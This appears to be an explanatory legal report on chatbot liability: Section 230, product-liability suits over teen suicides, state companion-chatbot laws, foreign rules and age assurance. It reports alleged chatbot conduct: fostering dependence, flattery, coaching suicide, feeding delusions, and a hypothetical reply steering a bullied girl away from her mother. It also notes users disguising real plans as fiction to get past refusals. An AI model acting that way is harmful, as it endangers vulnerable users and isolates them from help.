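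Other courts can learn from the ruling, but none has to follow it, because one federal trial judge's decision does not bind another. Conway was deciding a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume that Garcia's factual claims were true and ask only whether they would support a case. The defendants had no automatic right to appeal at that point, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a summary by the free-speech group FIRE. They asked for permission, and George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) records that Conway refused it in July 2025. The settlement in January 2026 ended the case before a jury could hear the evidence or an appeals court could review her reasoning.

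### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, partly to overturn a New York decision that had made an online service liable for users' posts because it deleted some offensive messages and left others. The law bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that comes from "another information content provider". If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Facebook.

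Section 230 protects services from liability for information provided by "another" content provider. That limit is a problem for chatbot operators such as OpenAI, whose own model composes ChatGPT's answers. Under one rule in Kuhl's summary of the case law, a service can be liable for its own speech, subject to the First Amendment.

Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so an operator that shares this work with a user is still a content provider. That definition counters an operator's argument that its model learned from other people's writing and that the user's message prompted the answer, or, on Character.AI, that users also wrote the character descriptions. Section 230 fits badly when the model writes a new message to a particular teenager about her troubles, and better when a chatbot finds a web page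 and copies a paragraph from it word for word.

Even when harmful material comes from a third party, Section 230 does not block every claim. Courts look at the duty the plaintiff says the company broke. Kuhl cited a case in which a woman could sue a website for failing to warn her that rapists were using it to find victims, even though other users' conduct had led to her injury. A claim that an operator ignored its own suicide flags similarly concerns the operator's own failure to act.

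Using Section 230 can also weaken the free-speech defence, because the operator has to say that the words came from someone else, while its First Amendment argument is strongest if the words are its own. Goldman notes that the defendants in Garcia relied on users' right to receive speech, which let them avoid saying who had produced it.

Plaintiffs are testing the same question outside product liability. In July 2026, a Delaware judge let activist Robby Starbuck continue a defamation suit alleging that Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, made false accusations against him. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), the judge found that ordinary defamation precedents were enough for the early stages of the case.

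### The operators' other defences

OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as a software-based service, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Google has argued that product liability doesn't suit a chatbot's changing outputs, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). Kuhl's reasoning supports both companies, since a chatbot adapts to its user even more closely than a video feed does.

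Families can answer that much of the product is the same for everyone. An operator may use the same filter threshold, memory system and standing instructions across millions of conversations, and users cannot inspect them, just as drivers cannot inspect the metal in an axle. This is a good reason to apply strict liability to those features, even if the individual replies are not products. Courts could reasonably accept or reject this reasoning, and they have typically regarded software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). But the argument that a chatbot is a service cannot defeat a whole case, because a service provider can still be negligent.

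**The outputs are expression.** Courts have often dismissed suits that blamed a death or injury on a film, song or game. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* describes "a mountain of case-law precedent" supporting Character.AI's motion to dismiss Garcia's suit. More recently, a court in Illinois rejected claims that the game platform Roblox had addicted its users, reasoning that expression keeps its protection even when it is powerful.

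The law professor Mary Anne Franks replies in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that speech is not always protected, and that some states make it a crime to tell a person to commit suicide. Unlike a song, a chatbot also responds to one person and has information about that person's situation. The free-speech defence should be weakest against claims about omissions, such as the failure to check ages or act on a flag, because a court can require those steps without favouring any opinion. It is stronger against claims that a chatbot was too warm or agreeable, because a jury would have to judge the chatbot's words, and a ruling against the operator might affect harmless conversations too.

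**Suicide has many causes.** OpenAI relies on this in *Raine*, pointing to Adam's suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT. Older case law helps defendants because American courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that broke the chain of causation. They made exceptions where the defendant's wrong had left the person unable to resist the impulse, or where the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide, as a hospital or jail does. Many courts now give more weight to whether the defendant could have foreseen the suicide.

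A user's history of suicidal thoughts does not by itself defeat a claim. The law generally holds a wrongdoer responsible for harm to a vulnerable person even if a stronger person would have escaped it, and a user who tells a chatbot that he is suicidal makes the danger easier to foresee. However, the history makes it harder to show that another design would have saved him. Chat logs give both sides unusually detailed evidence on this point, but they cannot show what he would have done after a different reply, so juries will have to rely heavily on expert witnesses.

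This is probably the operators' best defence. It applies whether the court calls a chatbot a product or a service, and a judge usually has to look closely at the individual case to resolve it.

OpenAI also attributed Adam's death to his misuse of ChatGPT, as Kang reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (2025). Product liability does not usually excuse a maker for misuse it could have foreseen. Carmakers, for example, have to consider crashes, even though crashing is not an intended use of a car. A chatbot operator knows that teenagers ignore terms of use and that some people will describe a real plan as fiction to get past a refusal.

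A company normally cannot use its terms of service to escape liability for physical injuries from a defective product, and minors can cancel many of the contracts they make. Misuse can still reduce damages in California, where a jury can lower an award to reflect the user's share of the fault. It matters more when the user worked hard to defeat good safeguards than when the operator's own system flagged the danger and the operator did nothing.

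### The state of the cases in December 2026

Most of the California suits against OpenAI are now coordinated in one San Francisco proceeding, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). One judge can manage the exchange of evidence and rule once on questions the cases share, while each family keeps its own claim.

San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), which Judge Stephen Murphy signed on 3 February, brought together twelve suits. OpenAI supported this, but Matthew Raine opposed it. Murphy included *Raine* anyway and paused all twelve suits until a trial judge was assigned, although the parties still had to discuss outstanding disputes over evidence.

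The request for coordination had covered eight of these cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths among the eight, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. The plaintiffs' lawyers blamed the same features in each case: a memory that stored intimate details, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, pressure to keep the conversation going, and constant availability. They also conceded "a paucity of appellate authority" on harm from chatbots.

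The proceeding had about two dozen suits in July, when lawyers told the court that the number could reach 50 or more, according to Swift (2026) in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Judge Ethan Schulman, who now oversees the proceeding, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) names Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix report four more private suits in October, which the plaintiffs' lawyers expect to join the proceeding.

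The February and August orders settled how the litigation would run. They did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product or whether its design caused any of the deaths. *Raine* remains part of the proceeding.

Several other cases are in federal court:

- ***Lyons v. OpenAI*, California.** The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions that led him to kill his mother and himself. Her estate is suing in the state proceeding. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause or dismiss the federal case in favour of the state one, as Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports. He noted that ChatGPT might have contributed to one death in a different way from the other. He did not decide whether it was a product.
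- **The Florida State University shooting, Florida.** A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 attack. OpenAI asked the court in September 2026 to dismiss her suit. It argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.
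- ***Gavalas v. Google*, California.** Joel Gavalas sued in March 2026 over the suicide of his son Jonathan, 36. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) reports that Jonathan first used Gemini for ordinary tasks such as help with writing. In May Google filed the motion to dismiss in which it argued that chatbot outputs do not suit product liability.
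- **Gemini on school laptops, California.** A North Carolina couple allege that the version of Gemini on their 13-year-old daughter's school-issued Chromebook drew her into an obsession and coached her in a suicide plan. The case moved to federal court in November 2026, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. The school supplied the device, so a court may have to consider what Google owed to a child whose parents had not chosen the product.

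## The forms that the duty takes in statutes

Legislators can set a duty in advance for every chatbot operator in a state, whereas courts decide whether a chatbot was defective only after an injury, and for one family at a time. By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to a comparison by three lawyers at the firm DLA Piper (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. Since that comparison, the governors of California and New York have each signed a second, much stricter law to protect minors.

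All twelve laws require operators to tell users that they are talking to software and to maintain a crisis protocol. The laws' lists of forbidden chatbot behaviour also overlap a good deal. They differ more in the form of the duty, meaning what the operator must do about that behaviour and what counts as a breach.

Suppose a 15-year-old tells an assistant that classmates are bullying her and asks whether she should tell her mother. It replies that her mother would only make things worse and that she can always talk to it instead. Few legislators would defend this reply, but whether the operator broke the law depends on the form of duty her state chose.

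### A protocol as a condition of operating

New York passed the first of these laws as part of its 2025 budget, and it took effect on 5 November 2025. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (2025) prohibits providing an AI companion without a protocol that makes "reasonable efforts" to detect and address expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. At a minimum, the protocol must refer the user to a crisis service. The law protects adults as well as children. It also requires a notice, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that, that the user is talking to AI.

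California's SB 243 followed on 1 January 2026. The law, published as *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), bars an operator from letting its chatbot engage with users without a crisis protocol, and requires it to publish the protocol's details on its website. Operators must also warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, and from July 2027 they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. For users it knows are minors, an operator must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

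Under a condition of this kind, a product team has to choose a way to detect disclosures, write the referral, make sure it appears, and record how all this works before launch. Until the team has finished, the product cannot lawfully run, even if no user has been harmed. Regulators can easily check for the most basic failure, a missing published protocol.

The duty takes a much weaker form for everything else the chatbot does. The bullied girl has not mentioned suicide or self-harm, so neither protocol duty covers the assistant's reply. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, criticise both laws for covering only expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and missing distress that emerges indirectly over a conversation. An earlier draft of SB 243 also required third-party audits, but legislators removed that requirement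 before the bill passed (Future of Privacy Forum, *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, 2025).

### Reasonable measures against listed outputs

Most of the 2026 laws, including those of Colorado, Washington and Oregon, list things a chatbot should not do with a minor and require the operator to take reasonable measures to prevent them. Tobey and colleagues find that the lists generally cover sexually explicit content, features that maximise engagement (such as points or rewards), and emotional manipulation, such as discouraging a child from asking adults for help. Many of the laws also require parental controls. The duties usually begin once the operator knows or has reason to know that the user is a minor, though Colorado and Georgia also require some operators to estimate ages.

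The reply to the bullied girl is the kind of output on these lists, but a single bad reply does not prove a violation, because the duty concerns the operator's precautions. An operator would have a good defence if it had trained its model to encourage children to confide in adults, tested it on conversations like hers and fixed the failures it found, but a poor one if it had only added a line to its system prompt.

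Colorado has done the most to explain what "reasonable" means. Its Chatbot Safety Act requires "technically feasible measures" against certain explicit sexual content and "reasonable measures" against responses that simulate emotional dependence or isolation from "real-world supports". On its face, the standard for sexual content leaves operators less room to argue that a safeguard costs too much. On 11 August 2026 the state's attorney general proposed rules listing what the office would consider under each standard, including how effective the available safeguards are and how well the operator tested, monitored, repaired and documented its product. The public could comment until 26 October. Tobey and colleagues found no comparable guidance in the other states and expect Colorado's final rules to influence how those states read similar wording.

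A team working under these laws therefore needs safeguards and also records that show which behaviours it tested, how often the chatbot failed, what it changed and whether the change worked. The standard will also rise as the technology improves, so a filter that was among the best available in 2026 may be judged inadequate in 2029. This flexibility is useful in a field that changes quickly, but it means an operator cannot be sure it has complied until a regulator or court agrees.

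The states using this form still set different product requirements. Washington requires operators to prevent a chatbot from claiming to be human to any user, while several other states require this only for minors. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives the effective date as 1 January 2027 in Oregon and Washington and 1 July 2027 in Idaho and Nebraska. Individuals can sue in Oregon and Washington, and Oregon sets damages of $1,000 per violation.

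### A bar on products capable of listed harms

Connecticut regulates the decision to offer the product. An operator may not make a companion chatbot available to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Tobey and colleagues describe Connecticut's list of these interactions as broader than those of the other states. The list includes offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions.

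California's legislature passed a similar rule, AB 1064, in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and other dangerous behaviour. In his veto message, reproduced in a California Legislature bill analysis, Newsom called such interactions abhorrent but warned that the restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a total ban for minors. He also argued that adolescents need to learn how to use AI safely and evaluate its output.

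Newsom's worry is serious because a language model can produce almost any text, given enough conversations. Suppose an operator's tests show that its chatbot discourages children from confiding in an adult in one of every 10,000 conversations where the subject arises. If minors have 50,000 such conversations a month, the operator should expect about five bad replies. It could argue in Colorado that its safeguards were as good as any available, but in Connecticut the same test report looks like proof that the harm was foreseeable, if the state's list covers that kind of reply.

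The operator would argue that "capable of" must mean more than a rare failure, since otherwise no general-purpose model could qualify. A court could sensibly accept this and judge the product as children use it, with its filters running, rather than the model alone. The statute leaves courts to decide what failure rate is acceptable. An operator gains little by not testing, because a harm can be reasonably foreseeable even if the operator avoided finding out about it.

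The product team has to justify admitting minors before it does so. It can try to elicit each listed harm with long and varied test conversations, and keep the product from minors until failures become very rare. It can also build a narrower product, such as a maths tutor that does not discuss personal matters. Or it can exclude minors, as Character.AI did from open-ended chat in 2025. Excluding minors protects them from the chatbot but also deprives them of any benefit from it, which was Newsom's objection.

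### A ban on named features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S9051B, a bill on AI companions for minors, into law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state Assembly had passed it unanimously, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). The law forbids operators to provide minors with twelve "unsafe AI companion features", which include suggesting that the chatbot is human, flattering the user and encouraging secrecy.

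The assistant's reply to the bullied girl would probably fall within the ban, which covers outputs that encourage a user not to seek help from "appropriate adults". The statute has no defence for an operator that took reasonable measures, so the state's case is much simpler than in Colorado, where the attorney general has to show that the operator's precautions were inadequate.

The law defines an unsafe feature as a "design feature" that generates the forbidden output "at any point" in an interaction. The one textual argument open to operators is that a stray sentence among millions is a malfunction, since nobody designed the chatbot to produce it. The attorney general would reply that "at any point" makes a single occurrence enough. The operator's reading fits the word "design" better, but it would be hard to defend if the operator had seen the same failure several times and not changed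 the model.

The legislature narrowed the bill in some respects and tightened it in others. The New York State Senate's original version, from January 2026, would have barred chatbots from referring to themselves as "I" or "me". It also let injured people sue, and if a chatbot had encouraged a user to self-harm, courts would have presumed that the chatbot contributed to the injury unless the company proved otherwise. The enacted version drops these provisions and leaves enforcement to the attorney general. But it covers flattery and sycophancy in general, while the January version covered only outputs that put flattery ahead of the user's safety.

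The change to the flattery clause makes it harder to know where the ban begins. If a chatbot tutor tells a pupil that her essay has a wonderful opening, it may be flattering her or giving accurate feedback. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that several categories are broad or undefined, which raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (quoted in Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called the New York law the strongest of its kind in the country, which is compatible with Gluck's concern. The attorney general may issue regulations to clarify the categories and may add other features that simulate companionship to the ban.

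A team preparing for New York's law will probably need a separate version of its chatbot, with a plainer persona and very little memory of personal matters. Many adults will get this version too, because an operator must use an approved method to establish that a user is not a minor before providing the features forbidden for minors. Operators had 65 days to build this version between the law's signing and its effective date.

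### Assessment, protective defaults and audit

California's SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It grew out of SB 243 and the failed AB 1064. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) reports that after AB 1064 failed, Common Sense Media, which had sponsored it, joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbot safety. Other child-safety and civil society groups objected to the measure and to writing such rules outside the legislature. The two organizations halted their effort, and legislators built on the measure's framework.

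Adam's Law regulates the process of building a chatbot as well as the result. The final text, which CalMatters (2026) publishes, sets these duties for an operator that allows minors to use its chatbot:

- Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, assess the risks its design poses to children, and take reasonable measures to reduce the risks found.
- Publish a child safety policy and maintain a crisis protocol.
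- Turn off persistent memory and push notifications by default, and limit a child to one hour in a session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.
- Take reasonable measures to prevent fourteen kinds of behaviour, including simulated romantic interest, excessive praise, and discouraging a child from sharing a health or safety concern with an appropriate adult.
- Make the safety controls easy to find, and test by January 2028 whether children and parents can actually use them.
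- Give outsiders a way to report incidents, and submit to independent audits, the first of them due by January 2029.

The rule on memory is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. An operator can let them reopen old conversations if it does not use those conversations to build a lasting profile. It can also leave persistent memory on by default if it has effective controls to stop that memory from weakening the chatbot's safeguards, for example by bringing up risky subjects again.

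This law allows a longer inquiry into the reply to the bullied girl than laws elsewhere do. Investigators can ask whether the operator's assessment considered the risk, what the operator did about it, and whether those measures were reasonable. If the chatbot had used weeks of earlier conversations to present itself as her confidant, they could also ask who had turned its memory on. The defaults of no memory and a one-hour limit would reduce some of the danger even if the model's training had failed, because the chatbot would have less opportunity to become her only confidant.

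Earlier drafts of California's SB 1119 went further than the final law. One gave operators a general duty to ensure that a chatbot did not pose an "unreasonable risk" of harm to a minor. Legislators removed this duty, along with a ban on expressing emotional attachment to a child and a default that would have stopped children from writing custom instructions for the chatbot. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) shows that they last amended the bill on 28 August, three days before it passed the Assembly.

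The loss of the general duty matters most for harms the law does not list. If a new feature endangers children in a way the fourteen behaviours do not cover, the operator must reduce the risk only if its own assessment identified it. A careless assessment could therefore lighten the operator's duty, at least until an auditor noticed. Adam's Law adds to duties under other laws without replacing them, so families can still bring the product liability and negligence claims described in the previous section. In effect, this leaves the courts to decide whether a risk was unreasonable.

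Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and deletes SB 243's special duties to known minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*), but most of their replacements do not begin until 1 July. As the two statutes are worded, California will therefore go six months without a specific requirement that chatbots remind children to take breaks. The crisis protocol and the general rule against misleading people into thinking they are talking to a human remain in force. An operator would be unwise to switch off its reminders during this period, since other states will require them and a jury might later ask why it did so.

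### The American laws compared

| Law | Form of duty | Products covered | Effective date | Who may sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 (2025) | Crisis protocol as a condition of operating | AI companions that simulate a continuing relationship | 5 November 2025 | Attorney general |
| California, SB 243 | Crisis protocol as a condition; some duties to known minors | Chatbots capable of meeting social needs | 1 January 2026 | Anyone injured by a violation |
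| Colorado, Chatbot Safety Act | Reasonable or technically feasible measures | Chatbots that simulate human conversation | 2027 | Attorney general; private suits unclear |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | Reasonable measures | Companion chatbots | 1 January 2027 | Individuals, for $1,000 per violation |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Reasonable measures | Companion chatbots | 1 January 2027 | Individuals |
| Connecticut | Bar on products foreseeably capable of listed harms | Chatbots that simulate human conversation | 2027 | Attorney general; private suits unclear |
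| New York, S9051B | Ban on twelve features | Almost any conversational generative AI | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general |
| California, SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Assessment, defaults, reasonable measures and audit | As SB 243, mainly where minors are allowed | 1 January 2027; most duties 1 July 2027 | Public prosecutors; children who suffer actual harm, or their parents |

Under Adam's Law, a child can sue over the crisis protocol, the defaults, the notices and the fourteen behaviours, but not over a missing risk assessment. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

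An operator that serves the whole country will often find it cheaper to build one version for the strictest state than to run a dozen versions. This is easiest for reminders that the user is talking to AI. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that some states require them every three hours for everyone and others only for minors, while Connecticut and Washington require them hourly for minors and every three hours for adults. An operator that follows the Connecticut and Washington schedule everywhere will meet the required intervals in all eleven states that MultiState lists.

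The same approach works less well for duties based on different ideas. A company could complete every assessment California requires and still break New York's ban with a flattering reply. It could also remove all twelve features that New York bans and still violate Adam's Law because it had not documented its tests or limited a child's hours.

### Which chatbots the definitions cover

These duties apply only if a product is legally a companion chatbot. SB 243 defines one as an AI system with a natural-language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. Adam's Law uses the same definition. The definition depends on what the system can do, so a company cannot avoid it by marketing the product for another purpose.

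New York's 2025 definition covers only systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The New York State Senate's text of S9051B defines a far broader category, the "covered AI companion", which includes any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". The system does not need to remember anything, seem human or offer company.

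California's SB 243 probably covers a general assistant that people use for homework, recipes and travel, and that remembers what they told it last week. Its memory lets it sustain a relationship, and because many people already interact socially with such assistants, its operator will find it hard to deny that it can meet social needs. Eichen and Leong also expect the definition to capture some general-purpose chatbots, though the Future of Privacy Forum thinks their operators may face continuing uncertainty. SB 243 exempts a bot that is "used only" for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance, but people use this assistant for much else.

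The operator might try to avoid coverage by removing the chatbot's memory. That would weaken the case for coverage but not clearly end it, because the definition mentions a continuing relationship as one way a chatbot can meet social needs. Turning memory off only for children would help the operator even less, because Adam's Law already requires that by default. It would make little sense for compliance with that rule to exempt the product from the law.

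Under New York's 2025 law, coverage depends on how the assistant behaves. An assistant that only answers questions does not ask the unprompted emotional questions that the definition describes, but one that greets a user by asking whether she still feels sad about her breakup comes much closer to meeting it. The operator can also cite an exemption for systems designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical assistance. S9051B removes nearly all of this doubt for minors. It covers the assistant because the assistant gives continuing, adaptive responses, and its exemption for efficiency and research tools does not help because it applies only to systems that cannot respond on other topics.

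An online clothes shop might rent a language model to answer questions about deliveries and sizes. California exempts the bot if it is used only for customer service. The exemption should hold even if the bot remembers a customer's last order and has a cheerful manner. It is less certain if a lonely teenager spends an hour telling the bot about school and the bot keeps the conversation going, because "used only" could refer to the shop's purpose or to what customers do. The shop's purpose is the more natural reading, but the shop would be safer if the bot changed the subject.

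New York's 2025 law also exempts bots that a business uses solely for customer service. S9051B adds the condition that the bot must be "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". A bot built on a general-purpose model can usually discuss almost anything unless someone restricts it. The shop's bot may therefore be exempt in California but fully covered in New York. There, telling a 16-year-old "I think the blue one would really suit you" might count as a personal opinion or as flattery.

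The shop can meet most of this requirement with a filter that recognises off-topic messages and returns a fixed reply. Read literally, "unable" is a demanding standard, because determined users can often get a model to ignore its restrictions. The statute also leaves unclear whether the bot may refer a customer to a crisis line if she says she wants to hurt herself, since the referral is arguably a response on another topic. No sensible regulator would penalise the shop for the referral, but the attorney general could remove the doubt in regulations.

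Other states fall between these approaches. Tobey and colleagues report that most of the twelve laws cover only chatbots with human-like features that sustain relationships, while Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use broader language about simulating human conversation. Every state except Hawaii has exceptions for business or other narrow uses. California also exempts video-game characters that can discuss only the game, and some stand-alone voice assistants. Adam's Law adds exemptions for employers that provide a chatbot to their staff and colleges that offer one only for education.

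Trade groups have asked for narrower definitions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that the California Broadband & Video Association called the state's definition too broad and recommended New York's. New York's S9051B has since made that state a less attractive model for the industry. A broad definition is useful in practice because children confide in products that nobody designed as companions. But it burdens companies such as a clothes shop, which must either restrict a fairly harmless product or study a law written for very different ones.

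### Forms used in other countries

**China** has come closest to regulating the relationship between user and chatbot. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft would have required providers to watch for signs of dependence and extreme emotion, remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and obtain a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor. A staff member would have had to take over the conversation if a user expressed an intention to commit suicide. The draft would also have barred providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact or induce addiction. Operators with Chinese users have to work from the wording in force, not the consultation draft described here.

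In **Australia**, industry bodies draft codes that become enforceable once the eSafety Commissioner registers them. The commissioner registered codes covering AI chatbots in September 2025, and they took effect on 9 March 2026. They require services to keep minors away from sexual material and from content that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and to use age assurance where the risk is high enough. The codes resemble the American lists of forbidden outputs but cover attachment less, so a chatbot that was possessive towards a lonely child but produced none of the prohibited content would be harder to act against under them.

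**The United Kingdom's** Online Safety Act is broad, but its definitions fit chatbots poorly. Parliament wrote the 2023 Act mainly for search engines and services on which users encounter one another's content. It can cover a site where users publish characters for other people, or a chatbot that searches the web, but it may not cover an assistant that only writes private replies to one person. Peart and colleagues note that general-purpose assistants have so far remained outside these definitions. The government announced in February 2026 that it would close the gap. If it does, these services would have to reduce content that promotes suicide or encourages serious self-harm. The duties would do less about memory, flattery or the pressure to keep talking, because they concern harmful content.

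**The European Union** has banned certain kinds of manipulative AI under its AI Act since 2 February 2025. The ban covers systems that use deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour, and systems that distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. It protects adults as well as children, and consent does not make a banned practice lawful. The ban applies only if the distortion is material and the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A regulator could plausibly use it against a companion app that exploited children's loneliness to sell them subscriptions, but would have more difficulty using it against the single reply to the bullied girl.

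Two other European measures may matter more for ordinary products. The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, counts medically recognised psychological harm as damage. It also expressly treats software as a product, so European claimants will not have to argue over whether a chatbot is one, as American families have. The European Commission plans to propose a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law aimed at manipulative and addictive design, in late 2026. Parliament and the member states must agree on the proposal before it binds operators, and agreement usually takes more than a year.

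## Deciding which users are minors

Most of the duties in these statutes protect only users under 18, and an operator rarely starts with good evidence of which users those are. It has an email address, a self-reported date of birth, and whatever the user mentions in conversation. The laws differ on how much more the operator must find out before it can treat someone as an adult.

### What the operator has to know

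Suppose a 15-year-old signs up for a chatbot with a birth year of 1990, and a week later mentions her sophomore biology class.

The most lenient laws protect a minor only if the operator actually knows she is one. California's SB 243 uses this standard for its break reminders and its rule on sexual material. As with COPPA, the operator can claim not to have known if no employee read the message that revealed her age. The standard also discourages companies from checking users' ages, because those that don't check will know of very few minors.

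Most of the twelve state laws that Tobey and colleagues compared also apply when the operator has reason to know a user is a minor. Georgia's *Senate Bill 540* uses the phrase "knows or reasonably should have known", so the biology class counts against the operator if a reasonable company would have noticed it. Some of Georgia's duties also cover any companion chatbot marketed to minors, whatever the operator knows about a user. But the state requires an age check only before a user reaches a feature that may generate sexually explicit material.

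From 1 January 2027, Colorado requires operators to use commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods to estimate the ages of account holders and other users, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). The special protections then apply to users the operator knows are minors.

Draft rules that the Colorado Attorney General (2026) published in August would make it hard for operators to remain unaware that a user is a minor. Operators could not rely on an inconclusive check to decide that someone is an adult. The office would also consider whether the operator ignored signs in the conversation, such as recurring talk of high school. One mention of biology class might not be enough, but repeated mentions over a month probably would be. The duty to estimate ages comes from the statute and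 does not depend on the rules.

The newest laws in New York and California reverse the default by requiring operators to protect every user until they have grounds to treat that user as an adult. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), an operator may provide the twelve features forbidden for minors only if the user is not a "covered minor" and the operator has used an approved method to determine this. The statute defines a covered minor as someone the operator actually knows is a minor, but an operator that never checked cannot rely on its ignorance, because it fails the second condition. The definition seems to matter mostly when an approved method mistakes a minor for an adult, in which case the operator has probably not broken the law until it learns the truth.

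California's Adam's Law, in the final text published as GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators either to determine each user's age or to apply the children's protections to all users. This duty takes effect six months before most of the protections, so an operator that chooses the second option will at first have few protections to apply.

| Law | When a user gets a minor's protections | Age check required | Can a typed birth date establish adulthood? |
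|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | The operator knows the user is a minor | No | Yes, until the operator learns otherwise |
| Georgia, SB 540 | The operator knows or should have known | Only before sexually explicit features | Often, unless other signs contradict it |
| Colorado, Chatbot Safety Act | The operator knows, having estimated the user's age | Yes | Not alone, under the draft rules |
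| California, Adam's Law | By default, until the operator determines the user is an adult | Yes, unless everyone gets the protections | Only through the device's age signal |
| New York, S9051B | By default, until an approved check indicates an adult | Yes, unless nobody gets the forbidden features | No |

### How operators can estimate age

Asking users to type their date of birth is easy but stops almost nobody. Many 9-year-olds have used chatbots, although the popular ones set a minimum age of 13. Until rules on age checks from New York's attorney general take effect, operators there may accept a user's claim to be a minor but not a claim to be an adult. This makes sense because a child has much more reason to pretend to be 18 than an adult has to pretend to be 15. Colorado's draft would count it against an operator if its sign-up form automatically filled in an adult's birth date.

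California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires operating systems, rather than apps, to ask for the user's age when someone sets up an account. When a user downloads and opens an app, the developer must request an age signal from the operating system or app store, which sends one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. Eichen and Leong expect age checks in chatbot apps to consist largely of receiving this signal and attaching it to the user's account.

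According to *AB 2023*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of another chatbot bill, a developer that receives the signal counts as having actual knowledge of the user's age range on every version of the product, even if it deliberately ignores the signal. The operator therefore can't claim that it didn't know, and a girl whose phone identifies her as 15 should get the same protection when she logs in on a laptop.

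But the Act does not make anyone verify the age entered on the device. If a minor set up her own phone with a birth year of 1990, the device sends the operator a false age. Families also share tablets, and a person who uses a chatbot only through a web browser may never send a signal. Without a signal, Adam's Law requires the operator to meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law, under which it must have "reasonably determined" that the user is not a minor. The attorney general proposed rules on this in May 2026 and was due to finish them by the end of the year. Eichen and Leong report that the draft accepts facial analysis, government identification and cryptographic methods, and rejects self-declaration.

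The Colorado General Assembly's *SB26-051* (2026), a similar law on device signals, protects operating-system providers and app stores from liability for a wrong signal if they made a good-faith effort to comply. Colorado's proposed chatbot rules would require operators to use such signals but forbid them to wilfully disregard reliable evidence that a signal is wrong.

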